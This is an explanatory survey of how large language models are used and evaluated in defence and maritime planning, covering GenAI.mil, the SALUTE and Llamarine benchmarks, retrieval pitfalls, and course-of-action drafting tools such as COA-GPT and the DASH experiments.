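# Large language models in defence and maritime planning: reliability and expert checking

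## Defence and maritime planning, and where language models are used in it

Defence and maritime planning is the staff work that turns a task, such as keeping a strait open or finding a missing trawler, into instructions that particular ships, aircraft and people can carry out. Armed forces, coast guards and the civil agencies responsible for shipping all do it. Most of the work is done through documents such as estimates, option papers, schedules and orders, so it is an obvious place to try a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that answers requests by producing text one piece at a time. This use is usually called decision support, meaning that the system informs or recommends and a named person decides. How well it works depends as much on the planning as on the model.

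### From a task to an order

The US Navy teaches planning as six steps. Tactical Training Group Pacific, one of its training commands, lists them as mission analysis, course of action development, course of action analysis (wargaming), comparison and decision, development of plans and orders, and transition. The College of Maritime Operational Warfare's *Maritime Staff Reference Guide* (2025) gives the same sequence, and the Sri Lanka Navy also uses six steps. The US joint process, for operations that involve several services, has seven. Judging by The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, a commercial summary, it differs mainly by starting with a separate initiation step and making the commander's approval its own step.

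Suppose a headquarters orders a small naval force to take 900 people off an island before a cyclone arrives in three days. The Sri Lanka Navy's doctrine expressly allows for a case like this, in which the adversary is a force of nature. In mission analysis, the staff work out what the order requires, what resources they have and what they don't yet know, then condense the result into a mission statement. Once the commander approves it, the Sri Lanka Navy's planners may send subordinate units a warning order, a preliminary notice containing the mission statement and the commander's intent and guidance, so that those units can start their own planning.

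The staff then draft courses of action, each a complete option for carrying out the mission that sets out who does what, where, when and with what. One might bring a large ship alongside the island's pier and load everyone in two trips; another might use small boats from the beaches, with helicopters for the sick. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* gives five tests for a draft. It must be feasible (possible with the time, space and resources available), acceptable (worth what would be given up for it), suitable (it achieves the task and its purpose), distinguishable from the other options, and complete (it addresses every task).

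The staff wargame the options that pass, playing each one against what the adversary might do. In this example, the adversary is a cyclone that might speed up or turn. In the sequence the Sri Lanka Navy describes, the staff next evaluate the remaining options against set criteria and against each other, and the commander decides. The staff then write the order and, as the last step, hand it over to the people who will execute it.

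A language model can produce text for every one of these steps, but mistakes are much easier to catch in some steps than in others. A reader can compare two options to see whether they differ, and can check tasks against a list. Feasibility is harder to judge from the text. If the pier has four metres of water and the ship draws six, the first option fails, however well it is written. An error like this made during mission analysis carries through into the drafting, the wargame and the order.

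Tactical Training Group Pacific distinguishes deliberate planning, which at the strategic level ends in a plan that "goes on the shelf", from crisis action planning, which is done under time pressure. A fast drafting tool is most useful in a crisis, when staff also have the least time to check the draft.

### The civil counterparts

Civil maritime planning is much like defence planning, but usually involves no enemy. The US Coast Guard has 11 statutory missions, including search and rescue, drug interdiction and port security, according to DefenseScoop's *Coast Guard hustling to refine and scale genAI ‘Ask Hamilton’ prototype* (2026). Some of the work is scheduling, such as deciding which cutter patrols where and where the buoys go. Some is traffic safety, where services ashore watch ships' positions and warn of danger while officers on board apply the COLREGs, the international regulations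 for preventing collisions at sea. A large part is regulatory. Marine inspectors check vessels against public law, and engineers review ship drawings against Coast Guard and Navy requirements.

Search planning is the most mathematical of these. Planners measure how thoroughly a search covers an area of sea with a coverage factor, C = W × L / A, where A is the area to search, L is the distance the searchers travel inside it, and W is the sweep width. The sweep width comes from measured trials and is the area under a "lateral range curve", which plots the chance of spotting the object against its distance from the searcher's track. For a search along random tracks, the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−C), or about 63% when C = 1. A language model can reproduce these formulas, but its answer is only as good as the value of W, which depends on the sensor, the sea state and the size of the object.

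### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. In the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the training text. In later stages, they reward answers that human raters prefer or that a program can verify. Current models also generate intermediate working before the final answer, and many can run searches. These methods make correct answers more frequent, but they do not guarantee that anything checks a finished sentence against the facts.

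People tend to read fluency as a sign of competence. With human authors they have some reason to, since someone who writes like a naval planner has probably spent years among naval planners and learned the facts along with the idiom. A language model can write like a planner without having the facts. It will nearly always get the format of an operation order right, because that format is highly regular and appears in a great many documents. But the depth of water at a particular pier may appear in a single chart, or in nothing the model ever processed, so the model may give a wrong depth, and a reader cannot tell from the text that it is wrong. Such an output is called a hallucination, which is a statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its sources but presented as fact.

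### Why these fields are hard for a general model

Developers train general models largely on public text, but operation plans, readiness reports and intelligence are mostly classified. Plenty of unclassified material is also out of reach. Cmdr. Jonathan White, who heads the Coast Guard's cloud, data and AI branch, told DefenseScoop about information held in PDF files, message traffic and internal manuals. Connecting a model to that material helps, but it also creates a security risk. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the software vendor Broadcom described a hypothetical system with access to maintenance schedules, supply records, readiness data and deployments. If someone asked it which units would run into trouble over the next 60 days, its assessment could be more sensitive than any document it drew on.

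Local facts also go out of date. Weather on the Great Lakes can turn dangerous within minutes, which is one reason the Coast Guard spent the 2026 season testing six uncrewed vessels that sent live wind and wave readings to its command centres (MarineLink, *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation*, 2026). A model without such a feed can only describe typical conditions, and its description will read just as well when it is wrong. Live records can also be flawed. In October 2026 the Defense Logistics Agency's chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, was still describing efforts to fix inconsistent practices and settle on one authoritative source of supply data (MeriTalk, *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*, 2026).

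Rules can also have exceptions that appear elsewhere in the same document. The Coast Guard's own guide to AI tools, MyCG's *AI tools update* (2026), is an example. One paragraph makes DHSChat, the Department of Homeland Security's chatbot, mandatory for tasks with sensitive data, including law enforcement data. A later passage also approves two other tools for sensitive or law enforcement data. A clerk who noticed the conflict would call someone to check. A model that received only one of the passages could answer confidently from it, and a colleague's model that received the other could give the opposite answer.

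Finally, few planning problems have a known right answer. A commander carries out one course of action, and nobody learns how the rejected ones would have gone. Wargames offer some evidence, but their results depend on the players' judgement. In mathematics or programming, developers can check millions of answers automatically and train models on the results. Checking a plan mostly requires a domain expert, someone whose training and experience in the field let them judge an answer without the model's help, and experts disagree. A model's high scores in mathematics are therefore weak evidence about the quality of its plans.

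### GenAI.mil and the office work

In December 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models that began with a version of Google's Gemini. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote to the whole workforce that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day", while the tool carried a reminder to double-check everything it produced, as Lopez (2025) reported in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*.

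OpenAI announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In mid-June OpenAI was planning a July start, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), but ChatGPT Mil went live on 31 August, together with a government version of Grok. At launch users got GPT-5.4 Terra, with GPT-5.6 Terra to follow, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. ChatGPT Mil handles controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Military Times, in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026), relayed a Defense One report that neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI intends the models on GenAI.mil for combat. Edwards also says the platform hosts tools at Impact Levels 6 and 7, above the unclassified tier, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts and with the Pentagon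 AI chief's description of higher classification levels as still to come.

OpenAI's February post described GenAI.mil as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel", but three million is roughly the number of people with access. The War Department's own release that month, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, claimed one million unique users. The department's technology chief put the figure at 1.5 million in June (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026), and it was over 1.7 million at the end of August. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 24 September 2026) reported a weekly count higher than the cumulative total a month earlier. If the two figures measure the same thing, a couple of hundred thousand people or more had joined since the new models appeared.

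The user count, though, may include people who logged in only once. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) reported over 1.6 million users and "tens of millions of prompts" over six months. That averages between about 12 and 60 prompts per user, depending on whether "tens of millions" means 20 million or nearly 100 million. Many users joined late and some must be very heavy users, but the average is far below the daily use Hegseth spoke of.

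Early users praised the portal for memos, slides and award packages, but some doubted that it could do much more, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. A source familiar with OpenAI's work gave DefenseScoop two examples of the portal's use, travel forms and responses to contracting opportunities. In June the CDAO also moved its search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents onto the platform. The CDAO says the tool often cuts research from months to hours, but gives no measurement. An error in this kind of work wastes money or causes embarrassment, and a supervisor usually sees the text before it has any effect.

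### Operational planning

Language models are used for some operational planning as well as unclassified paperwork. The department's announcement of ChatGPT Mil lists planning first among its uses, ahead of policy, logistics and administration, as Lopez noted in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. ExecutiveGov lists disaster response planning at Northern Command and the drafting of transport requirements as possible uses. The most concrete case comes from congressional testimony in May 2026, summarised by Military Times. Nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in Latin America and the Caribbean in six weeks, where a much larger staff would traditionally take six to nine months. That is four to six times faster, if the comparison is fair. However, this is the department's own account of an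 exercise, and it measures only speed. The testimony as reported does not include how many errors the order contained or how many the writers caught.

Officials also claim time savings for live events. Capt. Ryan Hetrick leads the Pentagon's generative AI task force. His team worked with staff from the FBI, the Coast Guard and the military to build an agent for spot reports (short accounts of an incident) for the 2026 football World Cup. MeriTalk quoted him as saying that the agent cut the process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

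The public record on AI in fleet operations mostly describes intentions. The U.S. Navy's Maritime Operations Centers are the headquarters nodes that collect information and direct its forces. *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Vice Adm. Mike Vernazza, commander of Naval Information Forces, told a conference in April 2026 that with AI in these centers "we'll create a powerful human-machine team" to anticipate adversaries and recommend the best courses of action. In the reported remarks, Vernazza named no system, date or test, and he spoke of AI in general, so language models may be only a part of the plan. Other projects, such as the Army research system COA-GPT and the Pentagon's Thunderforge programme, aim directly at drafting courses of action.

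The gap between announced and available tools is clearest in the Coast Guard. BGR named it as the one service that did not use GenAI.mil, but a U.S. Coast Guard message opened the platform to all its personnel. In July 2026 MyCG listed GenAI.mil, DHSChat and Microsoft's CoPilot Chat as tools that members could use immediately for drafting, summaries and research. Two projects closer to operations were at the prototype and proposal stage in the autumn. One dealt with cutter patrol schedules and buoy positions (ExecutiveGov's *Coast Guard to Open AI & Machine Learning Center at Academy*). The other, which is not a language model, was for automatically detecting targets in search and rescue video (ExecutiveGov's *Coast Guard Eyes AI for Search and Rescue*). The service's own assistant, Ask Hamilton, would answer from Coast Guard manuals and records, whereas a general chatbot relies on what it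 learned in training. In January White expected Ask Hamilton to reach full production within the year, and in July MyCG's guide listed it as "coming soon".

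## What the models know about the field, and what document retrieval adds

Developers who want a model to have specialist knowledge can train it further on texts from the field or use retrieval, which supplies relevant passages with each question and leaves the model unchanged. Before choosing, they would want to know how much a general model already knows, but few open tests measure this. The developers of MilBench, a test on US Army matters, keep its questions private so that they don't leak into training data. Only eligible government and allied personnel can get JointStaffBench. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, cite these restrictions among their reasons for relying on their own defence test.

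### How the SALUTE questions came about

The SALUTE team comes from two Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, which provided 96% of the funding. The team collected 8,119 US doctrine and government publications and about 89,000 news items and press releases from official US and British sources. It then set aside 1,200 passages for the test, 150 for each of eight kinds of question. Four are about doctrine: concepts, the purpose of roles and units, the steps of a process, and conditions and exceptions. The other four are about news, such as the purpose of a deployment.

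For each passage, the language model Qwen3-30B wrote questions that a reader could answer from the passage, then reference answers, then multiple-choice versions with wrong options close to the right one. This produced 8,163 open questions and almost as many multiple-choice ones. GPT-5 then graded every item from 1 to 5 for validity, and the multiple-choice items for difficulty as well. The team discarded anything that scored below 4, which left 2,638 open questions (about a third) and 973 multiple-choice questions (about an eighth).

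GPT-5 graded the questions for the filter and also took the test. Its score is probably a little too high, because the filter may have been more likely to remove questions whose official answer differed from the one GPT-5 would give without the source passage. GPT-5 had that passage when it graded, which limits the problem.

The first human check came after the filtering, when five practitioners from a defence company checked 400 of the remaining questions for factual correctness, support in the source and up to three other criteria. All 400 passed, but the rule was lenient. A practitioner accepted any question that failed no more than one criterion, so a question with a factual error could pass if it met the others. Pass rates on the individual criteria ranged from 87% to 97%.

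For the open questions, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, compared each answer with the reference answer and scored its correctness, completeness, relevance and overall quality. The scores below are from Park and colleagues. "8B" means a model has about eight billion internal numbers, which is small by current standards.

| Model | Multiple choice, % correct | Open answers, average of four scores (0–100) | Open answers, correctness only |
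|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.2 | 72.3 | 72.9 |
| Salute-LLM (8B, trained further on defence texts) | 86.0 | 64.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 78.1 | 62.8 | 61.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 77.8 | 53.5 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2 | 49.5 | 47.3 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 63.0 | 60.8 | 58.6 |

All these models beat the 25% that blind guessing would get on the multiple-choice questions, so they know a fair amount of public doctrine. But Tulu-3-8B came last of the unadapted small models on multiple choice and first on open answers, so a buyer could pick or reject it depending on which format they looked at. Staff officers ask open questions, and even GPT-5 scored well short of full marks on those. Qwen3-30B scored only 78% without the passages, on questions it had generated itself with the passages supplied.

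Some errors came from outdated knowledge. One question was why Secretary Hegseth thinks a "blemish-free record" harms military effectiveness. Qwen3-8B's answer named Lloyd Austin as the defence secretary, presumably because the model's training text ended before Hegseth took office, and then listed general virtues of leadership.

GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and GenAI.mil already runs newer models, so the table probably understates those models' knowledge of the field. But it covers only public, English-language and mostly American material, so it doesn't show how any model would do on another navy's procedures or on classified ones.

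### Training a model further

The team built its own model, Salute-LLM, from the version of Qwen3-8B that had been trained only to predict the next token. They first continued that training on the doctrine collection, then trained the model on 255,000 defence questions with answers, mixed with general ones. Finally, they used pairs of answers to train it to favour the better one. In the defence pairs, the worse answer had a deliberate flaw, such as a missing condition. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 72.0% at the start to 78.5% after the first step, 85.1% after the second and 86.0% after the third. The team estimates that the whole job took about three days on two or three processors, which is within reach of a navy's own research branch.

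Narrow training can also reduce a model's general ability. When the team left the general questions out of the middle stage, the model averaged 56.0 on general tests instead of 61.7.

Further training clearly improved Salute-LLM, but it is unsettled whether the model is better on facts than Qwen3-30B, which is nearly four times its size. Salute-LLM scored eight points higher on multiple choice, but the same process produced both the test questions and its 255,000 training questions, so it had been trained on this exact style of question. On the open questions, its lead came from completeness and relevance, and the judging model scored it slightly lower on correctness. Two human evaluators with defence experience scored answers to 100 of the open questions and rated it higher on correctness, by 55.6 to 52.6. GPT-5 scored well above both models with no defence training from the team. A small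 adapted model is still useful in practice because it can run on a ship or a closed network where GPT-5 is unavailable.

Salute-LLM did worst on the topics where planners need most help. It correctly answered about 80% of the multiple-choice questions about the steps of a process and about conditions and exceptions, compared with 98% of those about the purpose of an activity. Park and colleagues say that they do not intend SALUTE for real operations.

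### Llamarine: a maritime model and its developers' test

The best-known attempt to do the same for ship navigation is Llamarine, from the software company Aitomatic and the Japanese marine electronics maker Furuno. Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2025) further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 117 maritime books, 901 research papers and Wikipedia text, and in a second stage on 56,257 questions and answers. GPT-4o generated the questions and most of the answers, and another OpenAI model, o1-preview, did the harder calculations.

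The test for Llamarine has 1,065 questions. Of these, 400 came from the same process that produced the training questions, and people had asked the other 665 on the Stack Exchange forum. GPT-4o scored the answers on six qualities: clarity, practicality, brevity, logical flow, suitability for an expert reader, and use of examples. Llamarine's scores totalled 24.8, compared with 22.1 for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 and 21.9 for GPT-4o. In a separate comparison with open models, Llamarine scored 25.1 and the next best, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 23.0.

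The six qualities do not include correctness, so an answer could be clear, practical, brief and full of examples and still direct a ship to the wrong side of the channel. GPT-4o also wrote answers used to train Llamarine and then acted as the judge, which may explain the otherwise odd result that Llamarine beat GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote those training answers in two steps, analysing the question first, so Llamarine may have learned a fuller and more structured style than GPT-4o uses when simply asked a question.

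A judge that rewards specific examples will reward a figure whether or not it suits the case, and the developers' own sample question shows how this can mislead. The question concerns a vessel crossing from the port side, and Llamarine's answer gives specific distances, saying for example that a closest approach under 0.5 nautical miles deserves extra attention. The developers count such figures as a strength, but the COLREGs set no distances of this kind, and a sensible figure depends on the ships, the speed and the water.

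The paper says that leading maritime experts rigorously evaluated the model, but it reports no expert scores. The AI Alliance, the industry group behind the project, says that Furuno's experts validated the model's outputs, and quotes Llamarine's technical lead as saying that the model "gave the same safe answer every time". The group gives no data for either claim. The results are good evidence that further training changed how Llamarine writes about navigation, but weak evidence that it made the advice more accurate.

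### How retrieval works, and where it fails

Further training gives a model knowledge only up to a certain date, and that knowledge becomes outdated when standing orders change. Retrieval keeps the knowledge in documents that staff can replace. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe one such system in unusual detail, an assistant for Brazilian Air Force image analysts that runs without a network connection.

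Suppose paragraph 14 of a harbour's standing order requires patrol boats to stay at least 500 metres from the gas terminal. Three years later, the harbour issues a one-page amendment: "In paragraph 14, for 500 read 1,000, except for boats answering a distress call." An officer asks the assistant how close a patrol boat may go to the terminal. The right answer is 1,000 metres, or 500 for a boat answering a distress call.

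**Splitting.** The software cuts each document into passages. The Brazilian system uses passages of 1,024 tokens, each overlapping the next by 128 so that no sentence is lost at a cut. If nobody has loaded the amendment, the answer will still be 500, even if every later step works perfectly. If someone has loaded it, it becomes its own passage, which mentions neither patrol boats nor a gas terminal.

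**Indexing.** A second, smaller model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software stores each list with the document's title and page number. It deletes only exact duplicates, so if the harbour had reissued the whole order instead of amending it, the software would keep both the old and new versions of paragraph 14, because they differ by one number.

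**Searching.** The software converts the officer's question into a list in the same way and picks the 20 passages whose lists are closest to it. The original paragraph 14 will score well, and a paragraph about the gas terminal in another harbour might too. The amendment probably won't, because it appears unrelated to the question. Some systems also match words, which helps with rare technical terms but not here.

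**Re-ranking** uses a slower model to compare the question directly with each of the 20 passages and score the match. The Brazilian system discards weak matches and keeps at most five passages. Even if the amendment was among the 20, it could still be discarded here.

The language model receives the question, the selected passages and an instruction to answer from them and cite them. It can still misread the right passage, for instance by telling a boat on a distress call to stay 1,000 metres away. If the officer asks about something the order doesn't cover, such as a drone launched from the boat, the model may hallucinate a plausible distance.

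The citation protects the officer against some of these failures. An officer who opens the cited page will notice if it concerns another harbour or doesn't cover drones. The missed amendment is worse, because the officer opens paragraph 14, finds 500 metres, and trusts the answer more. The remedy is mostly clerical, since whoever owns the order has to load a consolidated text and withdraw the old one. The Brazilian system helps a little by clearing its saved search results whenever someone changes a manual. Otherwise it could reuse an outdated result for up to an hour.

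*EngineTalk*, by Maas, Smit and Linden, describes the Dutch navy's assistant for diesel engine maintenance, which stores each passage's publication date and favours recent material in its searches. This would rank the amendment higher, but it would do the same for every other recent document, and understanding the amendment would still require paragraph 14.

### What retrieval adds in practice

Park and colleagues also tried retrieval with the unadapted Qwen3-8B. Its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 77.3% to 80.9% and its average open-answer score from 55.2 to 60.4, while the time per answer rose from 0.37 to 3.94 seconds. Both scores were still below Salute-LLM's, and the team concludes that retrieval does not fully replace further training.

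The comparison is lopsided, however, because the team had removed the passages the questions were based on from the document store to keep the test fair. A headquarters would make sure that the governing passage was in the store. The experiment therefore measures how much related documents help when the governing passage is missing, and probably understates what retrieval would add in use. The team does not report a run of Salute-LLM with retrieval, the combination a navy might want.

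Dantas and colleagues gave their assistant and four air force image analysts the same ten multiple-choice questions on the fundamentals in a manual for identifying radars and other electronic targets. The analysts could consult the manual. Three of them scored 10 and one scored 8. The assistant also scored 8, equal to the lowest analyst, though the abstract describes this as matching "the human score". When it gave only the letter of each answer, the assistant finished in 7.1 minutes, against an average of 26.5 for the analysts. When it added a short justification for each answer, which the paper calls essential for auditing, it took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst.

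Ten questions are too few to distinguish systems that differ by one or two answers. The study also didn't test the systems without retrieval, so it cannot show what the manual contributed. No analyst worked with the assistant. The study measured the workload of writing a target report by hand (6 out of 7 for mental demand) but has not yet compared it with assisted work.

EngineTalk has no accuracy score because Maas and colleagues found it too hard to assemble representative test data. They relied instead on feedback sessions with crews, who were enthusiastic and thought they found information much faster. The sessions also revealed failures that a quiz would miss. Questions in Dutch tended to retrieve Dutch passages even when a more relevant one existed in English, so the developers now translate and rephrase each question and search several times. The manuals describe many engine configurations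 that a given ship doesn't have, and answers improved a great deal once the system took account of which ship the user was on. The system had particular trouble with numbers such as valve pressures and oil temperatures. About a decade of maintenance records added little, which the team attributes to their uneven quality. The developers report hallucinations without giving a count, but in their view there were not enough to make the system useless. They tell users to check the linked source every time.

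In the largest retrieval study, *Multi-Field Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Maritime Accident Root Cause Analysis*, Kim and Kim (2026) used 13,329 accident reports from the Korea Maritime Safety Tribunal and asked a model to explain the cause of an accident, with and without similar past cases. When they indexed each report's summary, causes and outcome separately instead of as one block, the search found 50% of the relevant cases, up from 18%, and adding word matching raised this to 55%. They estimated relevance from shared keywords, accident type, place and year, because no expert had labelled which cases were useful precedents.

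Retrieving past cases barely changed how often the system named the right main group of causes for an accident. The share rose from 77.1% to 77.4%, or about six more accidents if the researchers scored all of the roughly 2,000 reports held back for testing. Accuracy on more detailed cause labels improved somewhat more, and retrieval did correct some errors. In one case, the model without retrieval attributed an explosion to alcohol vapour because the crew had been drinking, but with retrieval it correctly named propane. The average score given by a judging model also rose with retrieval, from 3.34 to 3.72 out of 5, though this may reflect explanations that are more detailed and read more like a tribunal's.

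In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Maritime Accident Report Analysis*, Escribano Arias, Gomez-Lendinez and colleagues (2026) compared nine models on questions about British accident reports. The questions asked for a stated fact, an analysis of how events were connected, or a calculation from figures in the report. They conclude that the best model depends on the task. Velasco-Gallego and Chybowski (2026), in *Intelligent Solutions for Marine Operations*, commend the study for showing how such systems can help experts, but Velasco-Gallego also co-wrote the study.

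### Who judged the answers, and what a quiz leaves out

These studies use the word "expert" freely, and experts played quite different parts in them.

| Study | Where the questions came from | What counted as a good answer | Who or what scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Qwen3-30B, with a filter by GPT-5 and an audit by five practitioners | A model's reference answer | Answer key; GPT-OSS-120B; two people for 100 questions |
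| Nguyen and colleagues | A GPT-4o process and Stack Exchange users | Six qualities, none of them correctness | GPT-4o |
| Dantas and colleagues | A ten-question test on an air force manual | The answer key | The answer key |
| Maas and colleagues | Crews and technical staff | Users' own judgement | Users, without a score |
| Kim and Kim | Tribunal accident reports | The tribunal's findings; cause labels from fixed rules | Text comparison and a model |
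| Escribano Arias and colleagues | A questionnaire on British accident reports | Answers that experts had settled | Text comparison and models |

The British study's method probably makes the best use of experts' time. One expert extracted the answers, a second checked them, and a third settled their disagreements. Software could then score any number of models against the agreed answers. A judging model with a sound reference answer mostly has to compare two texts. Without one, as in the Llamarine test, it has to rely on its own knowledge of seamanship or else score answers on how well they are written. In SALUTE, the human and model judges ranked answers similarly, with correlations of about 0.8, but the model judge there also had a reference answer.

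Even a well-judged quiz measures only part of what planning needs. Each question tests one point that someone has already decided matters, while a plan depends on many points at once. Suppose an order rests on 20 points of doctrine, and a model gets each one right 92% of the time, which is GPT-5's multiple-choice score. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.92^20, or about 19%. A 92% score is therefore compatible with an error in most orders, though the true figure could be quite different because real errors would cluster and staff would catch some of them.

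A quiz also supplies a question that planning staff might not think to ask. In the island evacuation described earlier, the plan failed because the water at the pier was too shallow for the ship. A model might answer correctly if someone asked for the depth at the pier, and retrieval might find the chart. Neither the model's knowledge nor retrieval helps if the staff ask only for the fastest way to move 900 people and nothing in the request prompts a search for the depth.

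## How models draft courses of action, and how good the drafts are

Drafting a course of action is harder to test than answering a question, because the test has to establish whether the plan would work. Official interest in drafting tools is strong, and in 2024 the US government invited small businesses to propose ways to automate drafting for battalions, according to *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose their own system in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, and note that little evidence has been published on how well complete systems perform because of secrecy.

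### COA-GPT step by step

COA-GPT, from the US Army Research Laboratory, has the fullest public description of any drafting system because Goecks and Waytowich (2024) published the instructions they gave the model. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo without training it further, and everything the system adds about planning is in the prompt, the text the software sends to the model with each request.

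The prompt starts with standing instructions for the model to act as a commander's assistant and give every friendly unit one of two commands: move to a point and fight anything on the way, or engage a named enemy unit. The model must also explain why each course of action is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the five tests in the Marine Corps process. The fifth, completeness, becomes a rule that every unit gets a command, which doesn't guarantee that every task gets done.

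The doctrine comes next, in fewer than 80 words. It lists six forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, along with four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. It does not explain when to choose one over another, so any such judgement has to come from the model's original training.

The commander then supplies the mission. In the published test, 16 friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. The terrain description covered the river and listed the bridges' names and coordinates. A data file gave the type and exact position of every unit, including the 17 enemy units. A second version, built on a model that accepts images, also received a satellite picture with the forces marked on it.

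The model returns a course of action as a name, a short rationale and a list of commands, and the software draws the commands as arrows on a map. The commander types comments and the model revises the plan until the commander approves it. The software then runs the approved plan in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II and reports the score and the losses on each side. A draft takes seconds, and a final version with comments takes a few minutes.

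Because the commands follow a fixed format, an ordinary program could check that each unit has exactly one. Such a check would catch an error in the printed template, where the sample entry for an aviation unit contains a command addressed to the infantry unit in the entry above. As a result, the infantry unit has two commands and the aviation unit has none. The sample only illustrates the format and the error may have done no harm, but it is easy to miss among ten-digit unit numbers.

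### What the 2024 test measured

Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times. A plan gained 10 points for every unit that advanced over a bridge and every enemy unit it destroyed, and lost 10 for every friendly unit lost and every retreat over a bridge. Given only text and no human comments, COA-GPT had a higher average score than earlier programs that had learned the scenario by trial and error, one of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles. After human comments, the best version's average score was 3.4% lower than that of a human expert who played the scenario 15 times.

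That last figure overstates how well the model drafts, because the comments supplied much of the plan. The researchers gave the same two comments every time. One was already most of a course of action: it told the system to send only the scout to a particular bridge, divide everything else except the aircraft into two groups, and send the groups towards the enemy artillery. The result after comments shows that the model could turn a commander's idea into commands for each unit, but the score without comments is better evidence of its drafting.

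The scoring also hides losses. A unit that crosses a bridge and is then destroyed by enemy fire gains 10 points and loses 10, so it scores the same as a unit that never moved. COA-GPT lost more friendly units on average than the other methods, and the human expert lost the fewest. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because COA-GPT's units followed a single order for the whole battle, while the human could redirect units at any moment. That may well explain the gap, and it also means the plans made no provision for anything going wrong.

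The scenario left out most of what makes real plans infeasible. The enemy held fixed positions, apart from one aviation unit on a fixed patrol, and the model had every enemy unit's exact location. The commands contained no times, and the description did not mention fuel or supplies. The game is also nearly deterministic, so ten runs of the same plan give similar results, and each version's 50 runs are closer to five independent results than to 50. The prompt specified "a single military course of action", so the test cannot show whether the system offers a commander real alternatives. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, and a current model would probably score higher, but a higher score would still be weak evidence of how it would perform in a real headquarters.

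The laboratory has kept developing the system. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), COA-GPT was part of Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. Leaders can now convey their intent by drawing on a shared map, and researchers can swap one AI component for another. The article refers to cutting planning time from days or hours to seconds, but it contains no results, and the Army issued it on 24 July, during the exercise. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), issued after the exercise, announced that the service was ready to expand Next Generation Command and Control, a wider system that combines data from the Army's separate command systems. No results for COA-GPT seem to have appeared by early October.

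### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published more figures from its 2025 DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software teams built planning tools at short notice and the Air Force compared the tools' courses of action with those of military staff. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude discussed the second experiment in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) and The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The Air Force's own accounts are *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* and, for the third experiment, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The four accounts agree about speed but differ on how many of the options would have worked.

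| Experiment | Speed | Workable options | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Planning seven times faster | No more mistakes than the staff made | Air Force claim in Breaking Defense |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | 10 options in about 8 seconds; staff wrote 3 in 16 minutes | Not all viable; no share given | Claude, in Breaking Defense and The War Zone |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Under 10 seconds; 30 times as many options as the staff | "On par" with the staff; in one case 70% valid | U.S. Air Force |
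| DASH-3, September 2025 | Under a minute; staff took about 19 minutes | 97% for the best tool; 48% for the staff | U.S. Air Force |

The errors in DASH-2 were subtle. Claude gave the example of a tool that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He blamed the two-week development time and expected later versions to do better. His account and the official one can both be true. If staff working under time pressure also wrote many plans that would have failed, a tool could match their accuracy and still produce many bad options.

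Models can produce more solutions than planners have time to read. The Air Force reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At one minute per solution, a planner would need more than 100 hours to read one vendor's output.

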